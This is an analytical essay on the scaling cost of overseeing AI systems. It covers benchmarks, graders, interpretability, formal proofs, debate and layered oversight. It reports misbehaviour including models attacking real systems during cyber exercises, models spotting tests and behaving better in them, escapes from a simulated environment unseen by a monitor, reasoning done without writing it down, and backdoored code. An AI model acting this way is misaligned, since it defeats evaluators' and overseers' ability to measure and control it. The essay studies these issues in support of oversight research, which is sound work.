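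Baselines cost more per month when tasks are longer and when the baselines stay useful for less time. If baselines for 8-hour tasks remain useful for two years, the $240,000 in the earlier example comes to $10,000 a month. If baselines for 40-hour tasks last only one year, their $1.2 million cost comes to $100,000 a month. Time horizons could grow from 8 to 40 hours in about nine months if they double every four months, or in about 14 to 16 months at Lee's slower rate of doubling every six or seven months. Building the tasks also takes time, so models may solve a benchmark before its creators have finished it.

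According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks, and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

Other methods don't depend on fixed tasks, but each has a drawback. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's evaluations for one danger threshold, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's job. They said no. The survey took few resources, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that outsiders may not trust a developer's survey of its own staff. Experiments that measure how much AI helps people do real work are more direct but can take months.

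Outside assessors can also examine a company from within. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes an assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But readers may not be able to check the conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Cheaper evaluations and their errors

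Ndzomga tested whether a smaller set of tasks could replace a full benchmark. The method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the information the result gives about its ability is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 for a task the agent has an even chance of solving and 0.0475 for one it solves 95% of the time, so the first task gives about five times as much information.

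The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. In Ndzomga's comparisons, the best selection methods kept the ranking of agents close to the original, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, and ordered at least 90% of pairs correctly. They were much worse at predicting actual scores, explaining 90% of the variation in the easiest test but 54% in one of the harder ones.

That is a serious drawback for oversight, because a developer usually needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, not whether it beats another model. The filter also discards the tasks that almost no agent can solve, which testers need to put an upper limit on a model's abilities. It doesn't reduce the cost of building a benchmark either, because testers need earlier results on every task before they can choose which to keep.

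Adaptive testing uses the same principle but picks each task according to the model's results so far. A strong model gets harder tasks and a weak one gets easier ones, so testers waste fewer attempts. But the score is reliable only if the testers know how hard each task is for AI agents, and how long a task takes people can be a poor guide to that. In CFAgentBench, the tasks that people could do fastest were the hardest for the agents.

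Testers can also stop an attempt once they can predict its outcome. *EarlyEval* reports that this substantially reduces steps and tokens while largely preserving each agent's score and rank. Stopping early is riskier when testers are looking for dangerous behaviour, because they never see what the agent would have done later.

Models can write some evaluation tasks. Claude wrote many of METR's shortest tasks, which take people less than a minute. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing an evaluation from scratch is harder than varying an existing task, so models could still make task generation cheaper. So far, though, the savings have been on the shortest tasks, for which human baselines were already cheap.

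Model graders could save the most money where a program can't check the answer. Wahi tuned one to rate code quality on a five-point scale. It matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, with an average error of 0.57 points. Another model produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54, so agreement with human experts could be lower.

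Running more tasks doesn't correct a biased grader. If a model succeeds half the time and the grader wrongly passes 10% of its failures, the measured success rate will be about 55%. With 1,560 tasks, testers could mistake that error for a real improvement over a model that an accurate grader had scored at 50%.

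## Assumptions that fail for learned systems

The cost data from software engineering depends on assumptions that engineers seldom state, because ordinary programs more or less satisfy them. Five of these assumptions fail, at least in part, for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions people wrote.

| Assumption | What depends on it in software |
|---|---|
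| Size tracks how much there is to check | Forecasts of effort from lines of code |
| A specification exists | Test oracles and formal proofs |
| Modules limit interactions | Checking a large system one part at a time |
| Changes have local effects | Re-running only some tests, or repairing part of a proof, after a change |
| Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use | Estimates of failure rates from test runs |

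Some of these failures make checking more expensive. Others only mean that nobody can forecast its cost from software data.

### Size

Lines of code are a crude measure of a program, but people add most lines for a reason, and someone has to check what they do. A language model needs very few. nanoGPT, a teaching version of OpenAI's GPT-2 by Andrej Karpathy, defines the whole network in about 300 lines of Python. Those lines can describe a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or one with 1.5 billion, depending on a few settings, and either model produces gibberish until someone trains it.

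Counting parameters instead doesn't help much. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a model's parameters to a compiled binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from a program. Developers choose the number of parameters before training, so it stays the same while the model learns arithmetic or French. Later training can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, or to stop refusing them, without adding parameters.

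No one has established an exponent for how oversight effort grows with parameter count, and the exponents that could be borrowed from software would support almost any forecast. Going from a billion parameters to a trillion multiplies the effort by about 2,000 if the exponent is 1.1 and by a million if it is 2. Some tests may need no extra cases for the larger model. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence for either model, although each run takes more compute on the larger one.

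A better measure might count the parts of a network that contribute to each step of an answer. Much of a language model consists of neurons, small units that each combine many numbers into one. In a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. The study covered 23 open models, including four families in which every neuron is available for every token:

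| Family | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 0.43 |
| Granite | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 0.24 |

The exponents compare only the smallest and largest model in each family. If the effort of explaining one step were proportional to the number of neurons involved, it would grow more slowly than the number of parameters. But interactions between neurons could make it grow faster. In Gemma 3, 14,000 neurons form about 98 million pairs, while 286,000 form about 41 billion. If someone had to check every pair, the exponent would double to 1.3. Even with an accurate count of active neurons, a tester wouldn't know how many kinds of bad behaviour there are to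 find.

### Specifications

Tests and proofs both check software against a specification of what it should do. The software that runs a language model can have a specification, which is why Donaldson and others are trying to verify such software. A specification for the model's answers is much harder to write. Developers often say that a model should be "helpful and harmless", but whether an answer is harmless can depend on facts that aren't in the conversation. For example, a request for the names of a company's night guards could come from its payroll office or from a burglar.

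Even a complete record of what a model did may not be enough to determine whether it did anything wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts stated which systems belonged to the exercise. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name.

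Anthropic considers that reckless. But when its researchers re-ran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so some of the fault lay in what the task left unstated. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were misaligned.

Oversight takes more work without a specification because people have to keep judging the model's outputs themselves. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 borderline transcripts as a reference set, and each takes half an hour to grade. Grading the set once takes 500 hours. If the developer revises its standards four times a year and regrades the set each time, that adds 2,000 hours a year, even if the model and the transcripts stay the same.

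Developers can write down more of what they want, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. These documents help graders agree, but someone still has to interpret them. Narrow rules do more to reduce cost. "Contact only the machines on this list" is a complete specification that ordinary software can enforce, and it would have covered all four incidents. But a developer can write such rules only for harms it has thought of, and a model that obeys all of them can still give terrible advice.

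### Modules

Dividing a program into modules reduces the work of checking it only if the modules barely affect each other. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, argues that machine learning makes this separation very difficult, and summarises the problem as "changing anything changes everything".

For example, suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and the two always rise in proportion in the training data. Training might give each half of the weight. If an engineer removes the number of rooms and retrains the model, the weight on floor area doubles, even though the engineer changed nothing else. Sculley and colleagues say the same happens with changes to training settings and the choice of data. They draw on engineering experience and don't measure the size of the effect. One remedy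 they suggest is to train separate models and combine their predictions. Even then, improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

Researchers who looked inside large networks found little evidence of natural modules. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. If superposition is common, nobody can understand a network one neuron at a time. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that network instead.

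Findings from late 2026 challenge this picture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the new explanation of the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to a V shape common to both. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls each one a pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

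*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, tests a related Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But the test left alone a group of neurons that are always on. With that group included, inneratom-ai finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

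Two other groups reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a model's computations through its own neurons takes no more units than tracing them through concepts extracted by a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

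Some researchers are not convinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that single neurons explain AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, worse than combinations of neurons do. Cammarata has a plausible answer to the AlexNet result, which is that old networks may be poor guides to new ones. When Cammarata retrained another early image network with modern design improvements, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

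Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons do not by themselves make a network modular. Olah compares neurons to variables in ordinary programs. Every variable in the seL4 kernel has a clear meaning, but the kernel was still hard to divide because almost everything in it is connected to everything else. To lower the scaling exponent, researchers would need to find groups of neurons that affect the rest of the network only through a few connections, and check that those groups stay separate on unusual inputs.

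The new findings could more easily reduce the work of reading a network. If agents can describe neurons reliably, the work of labelling them grows in proportion to their number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons rose 36-fold while the number of parameters rose 100-fold. Anthropic's own interpretability team used to aim at decomposing networks completely, but for now it gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating incidents (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

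### Local changes

After a change, Google runs only the tests that depend on the changed code, and the seL4 team repairs only the affected part of its proof. Both savings rely on knowing how far the effects of a change can reach, which isn't always possible in ordinary software. Donaldson reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services saw automatic proofs fail after small, seemingly unrelated edits. On one product, the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases.

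Training has no equivalent of Google's dependency links. A training step can adjust every parameter, and its effects can appear far from the subject of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws not disclosed to the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. Re-running only the coding tests would have missed this. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security class, so developers could not have predicted it from the kind of code alone.

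The safe response after a model changes is to rerun every test. At $1.84 an attempt, the average that Kapoor and colleagues paid, a suite of 10,000 tasks costs $18,400 for each version of a model, or $920,000 for 50 versions. Testers would pay only $92,000 if they could identify the tenth of the tasks that a change might affect, but at present they can't.

Interpretability might eventually help testers choose which behaviours to check after a model is updated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a model before and after further training. The comparison helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. These new behaviours reused functions that neurons already had. If the same holds for ordinary updates, testers could concentrate on behaviours connected to the neurons that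 changed most. But finding a planted behaviour is easier than showing that an update had no other effects.

A passed retest also calls for caution, because most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. A model can therefore fail to answer dangerous questions after an update and still contain the answers.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged and tightening the software that controls what an agent can access. Engineers can test the new software in the usual way. They may still need to repeat some tests of the agent, since it could respond to a new restriction by trying something it hadn't tried before.

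### Behaviour in tests and in use

Most programs cannot tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's engine software was an exception. Regulators announced in 2015 that it detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had programmed it to do this, but language models can acquire a similar ability without anyone intending it.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a search of the model's internal activity for signs that it suspected it was being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model appeared to consider that it might be in a test. Of individual conversation turns, 7.6% showed clear signs of awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 6.5% of turns the signs were only internal, so someone reading the model's text would have noticed about one in seven of the clear cases. Given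 its other evidence, Anthropic considered the rate low enough to trust its overall picture of the model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the American level within months.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better in it. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic asked a Claude model to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model misbehaved less when it concluded that it was in a test than when it concluded that the situation was real. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. By contrast, all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made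 no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how quickly this can change between versions. peralice took a task that encouraged cheating and added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's findings.

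The effect on the cost of testing depends on how many tests a model recognises. Suppose it recognises a share r of n tests and behaves perfectly in those, whatever it does in use. Only the other (1 − r)n tests are informative, so if there are no failures, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

If a model recognises 29% of 3,000 tests as tests (r = 29%), the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.14% instead of 0.1%, and testers need about 40% more tests to bring it back to 0.1%. If r is 99%, the bound is 10%, and they need 100 times as many tests. If nobody knows r, the tests can't bound the failure rate. These bounds are also optimistic, because they assume that the tests a model fails to recognise are a fair sample of real use.

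Models can also make the reverse mistake. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, models connected to the real internet mostly reasoned as if they were in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 held this view despite considerable evidence against it. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Clearer evidence led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous proof.

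Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of a problem this severe. None had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since added such a test. In one recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty about another incident. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree on whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test.

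When tests don't predict how models behave in use, developers also have to search through what their models have already done. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then scanned 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this larger scan initially flagged. People would have needed about 153,000 hours to read those at one minute each. The larger search found no further incidents of similar severity, but the work such a search takes grows with how much people use the models, regardless of the models' size.

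Watching models while they work complements testing, but it is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One is the tendency of models to write down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out its reasoning, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes.

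AISI also tested whether models could leave a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网 notes that the tested version lacked its usual safeguards and ran in the least protected environment, and that the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

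Written reasoning is easy to use as evidence because anyone can read it. As it becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on examining a model's internal activity, which requires access to the model and specialised tools. Lindsey gives this as one reason for the change in Anthropic's research priorities. Developers can also measure the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, which OpenAI has started to track. If the gap is known and stable, they can correct test results for it, but they would have to measure it again for every new model.

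### Proofs about a network

A trained network is a mathematical function, so people can prove properties of it directly if they can state them precisely. A typical property is that no small change to a particular image will make the network classify it differently. Many networks use neurons that output max(0, x), so each neuron is either off (for negative x) or passes its input on unchanged. A network with n such neurons has up to 2^n combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

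A prover doesn't have to try them all, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete. This places it in a large family of problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Their proof shows that a network can encode a standard logic puzzle. In the puzzle, each clause lists three conditions, and at least one of them must hold. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for conditions that hold and 0 for those that don't, then

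1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. Asking whether its output can ever equal the number of clauses is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

This result covers the worst case, and practical networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify networks, added an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many, and later editions kept it. But some of the tasks for this classifier let only one pixel vary, which leaves much less of the network's behaviour to analyse. Cammarata studies language models with trillions of parameters, and even one trillion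 is about 7,000 times as many as the classifier has.

Language models are hard to verify partly because they have more parameters, but also because it is hard to specify what to prove. For an image classifier, we can state precisely that the label should stay the same when the pixels change slightly. For a language model, changing a few words can reverse the meaning of a question, so the answer often should change. Even with a better prover, someone would still have to define which changes should not affect the answer.

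In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explored whether understanding a network could shorten proofs of its accuracy. They trained small networks, built like language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, and proved lower limits on their accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million (64^4) possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but a fifth number would raise the total to more than a billion.

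A shorter proof relies on an explanation of how the network works. Here, the explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. The proof can then skip most of the individual inputs, but it has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the network actually has. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy, while shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network.

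The main difficulty is that trained networks contain many small, patternless irregularities. To keep a proof short, we have to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, and the resulting error bound grows with each part of the network. If each of ten parts doubled the possible error, the final bound would be about 1,000 times the original, and the guarantee would probably be too weak to be useful. Verifying a larger network this way could therefore take less effort per parameter but prove less about the network. Any scaling exponent for such proofs would have to be measured with the strength of the guarantee held fixed.

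### Assumptions that survive

Sampling statistics don't depend on how a system works inside. The rule of three gives the same bound on the failure rate for an aircraft controller and a language model, as long as the trials are independent, resemble real use and are scored reliably. The number of test cases needed to compare two models doesn't depend on their parameters either. Developers can make tests more like real use by drawing them at random from actual requests, although that only covers current use.

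Checks on outputs also work for learned systems, because the effort they take depends on what a model produces, not how it produced it. A proof assistant takes as long to check a proof from a trillion-parameter model as the same proof from a student. The same goes for running a test suite on a program or confirming that a decompressed file matches the original. These checks work even if the model recognises a test, since a wrong proof fails either way. They require a specification for the output, which is common in programming and mathematics but rare in advice.

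The software around a model is still ordinary software that people write in modules, so the data on the cost of building, testing and proving such code applies to it directly. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Noticing that they were not isolated did not require understanding a neural network. A short script that tried to open an outside web page before each exercise, and cancelled the exercise if the page loaded, would have added a few seconds per run.

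## Using models to check other models

When a task has no specification, someone has to judge the result. If people judge a fixed share of a model's outputs, their work grows in proportion to the number of outputs. A second model could do most of the judging, so that people's work would grow slowly or not at all. This works only if checking an output is easier than producing it. Otherwise the checker would have to be as capable as the model it checks, and people would have no better reason to trust it. The checker's errors also have to be reasonably independent of the first model's.

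Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are bad, and the checker misses one bad output in ten. If it is equally likely to miss any bad output, 50 get through. But if half of the bad outputs come from a misconception that the checker shares, it misses all 250 of those and a tenth of the other 250, so 275 get through. A proof assistant doesn't share a model's misconceptions, but it can only check formal proofs, and most outputs aren't formal proofs.

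### Checking and producing

When a number is the product of two large primes, a computer can check a proposed factor in a moment, but finding one can be practically impossible. Confirming that a number has no factor in some range is harder than checking a proposed factor, because the checker may have to search the whole range. Oversight mostly involves claims of this harder kind, because a reviewer wants to know that a piece of work has no serious flaw.

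In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model, gpt-oss-120b, could check solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The model judged either whole solutions or single errors that a search had already proposed. It ranked a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a good one 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time for proposed errors, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the difficulty of checking a solution therefore lies in finding the error.

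### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In their theory, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed how the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation.

Suppose a model has drafted a long contract, and checking it takes T steps, many of which need human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is ambiguous. Debater A writes out every step and its result. Debater B names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. B has no real error to name if A is honest, but if A is lying, an honest B can work through the steps and find the error.

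| Who | Cost of a debate about T steps |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | Computing proportional to T log T, slightly more than doing the task |
| Dishonest debater | Unlimited computing, which still doesn't let it win |
| Judge, in human judgements | A fixed number, whatever T is |
| Judge, in other computing | Proportional to log T and to the length of one question |

Human effort per debate therefore has a scaling exponent of 0. People judge debates only during training. Once the model is in use, its output stands unless the opposing model objects, so human work doesn't grow with use either. This relies on the opposing model looking for flaws as hard as it did in training.

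*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation made of simple logic operations, one debater writes down the result of each operation and the other gives the number of a faulty one. The judge reads that number, the operation's recorded result and its two inputs, a total of log₂(number of operations) + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. However, the theory gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and the number of bits doesn't measure the judge's time, since one yes-or-no question about a contract could take a lawyer an afternoon.

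The judge's work stays small only under several assumptions:

- People could have verified the whole argument by reading all of it carefully. If a model reaches its answer by reasoning that nobody could follow even slowly, checking one step settles nothing.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- The judge is right about the disputed step. The 2023 theory allows judgements to vary at random but leaves open whether debate can tolerate consistent mistakes.
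- The debaters really compete. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

Allowing judgements to vary also increases the number of human judgements needed. That number grows as K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in the judgements can change the final answer. Even with K = 1, the 2023 protocol has the judge check a probability to within 1 in 600, using about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Proofs like this often use much larger numbers than necessary, but even a fixed number of judgements can be too many to collect. In the worst case K is as large as T, and debate stops saving human judgements once K exceeds roughly the square root of T.

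Chen and colleagues offer an alternative with one model and no opponent. It works if the task is robust, meaning the final answer stays the same when a small share of the judgements behind it are wrong. People can then check a sample of the judgements. If the answer stays the same with up to 1% of them wrong, people need to check on the order of 100, however many the task involves. They may have to check every judgement if a single wrong one could change the answer.

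### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out a million steps takes A a lot of computation, so other versions of debate work recursively. A splits its claim into parts, B challenges one, and they repeat this with the challenged part until the judge can check what remains. If A splits the claim in half each time, a million steps take 20 rounds. However, a dishonest A can hide a flaw so well that neither debater can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

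Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false. But A divides the candidates for the smaller factor into four equally likely ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. B knows that one of these four statements is false but would have to factor the number to learn which, and A wins if B challenges the wrong range.

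*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives B a different task. B only estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and A has to pick an estimate and mark it as too high or too low. Here, B gives each range a 25% chance of containing the factor. A can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where B's estimate is off by 25 percentage points. After another split, the error falls to about 6 points, and after one more, to less than 2. A's reward depends on the size of B's error, so A gains very little by lying.

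B needs extra computing to produce such estimates, and the amount grows as q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This expression equals 128 for two parts, about 16,000 for four and about 11 billion for ten. The method is therefore practical only if A splits its claims into very few parts at a time.

An honest A also has a harder job, because B can give low estimates to many true statements. A can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it would still be true even if nearly a sixth of all the studies were faulty. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable, since a 1% chance of error in each step can make the whole proof more likely wrong than right. The protocol rejects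 unstable arguments, which protects the judge from false ones but also means that debate can't confirm some true ones.

The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Oversight as a game

These theorems don't show how often real models would succeed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT estimate this by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a stronger opponent called Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They rate the players with Elo scores, the system for ranking chess players:

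chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins one game in 11, or 9%. In each game, a model has one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. A separate general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. The researchers then fitted how skill in each role changes with general ability, and used the fits to estimate how often oversight succeeds against a model with a general rating 400 points higher:

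| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap | Who gains from more general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading a debate | 51.7% | The Guard |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% | Both, but the Guard more |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% | Both, but Houdini more |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | The Guard |

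A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in Debate, while a Guard that played at random would almost never win the other three games. Debate may therefore not be the safest of the four, even though it looks that way.

These estimates already use the best number of layers for each game. With several layers, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each contest is easier, but the overseers have to win all of them. Suppose the final model is 800 points stronger than the first Guard, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance of success is then:

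| Layers | Chance of winning each contest | Chance of winning all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Without the 400-point advantage, one layer is best, and it succeeds only 1% of the time. Adding layers therefore helps only if overseers already have an advantage. A developer would also have to repeat the process for later models. Even if each round had only a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would reach about one half after 69 rounds.

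The percentages probably don't carry over to real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, a narrator model decided who won the wargames, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. More capable models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. That advantage should stop growing once models nearly always write working code, so extending the fitted line to much stronger models would be a mistake. The rule about layers is more likely to hold because it follows from the arithmetic, but the arithmetic multiplies the chances of success, which assumes the contests are independent.

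### Shared mistakes

Having several programs vote on each output relies on the same assumption, that their failures are independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported evidence against it. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main run. Individually the programs were very reliable, but they failed together more often than independence predicts. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures. Supporters of voting replied that better development methods could make failures independent, and cited their own experiments.

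In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using different models and programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two of these programs fail, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous if the points lie almost in a line. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

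Voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for the majority vote of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. The remaining failures look like shared mistakes. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each, and about 5,400 of the 17,296 possible trios contain at least two of them. If each of those trios failed on 419 inputs, the highest count for any trio, the average over all trios would be 131, almost exactly the reported figure.

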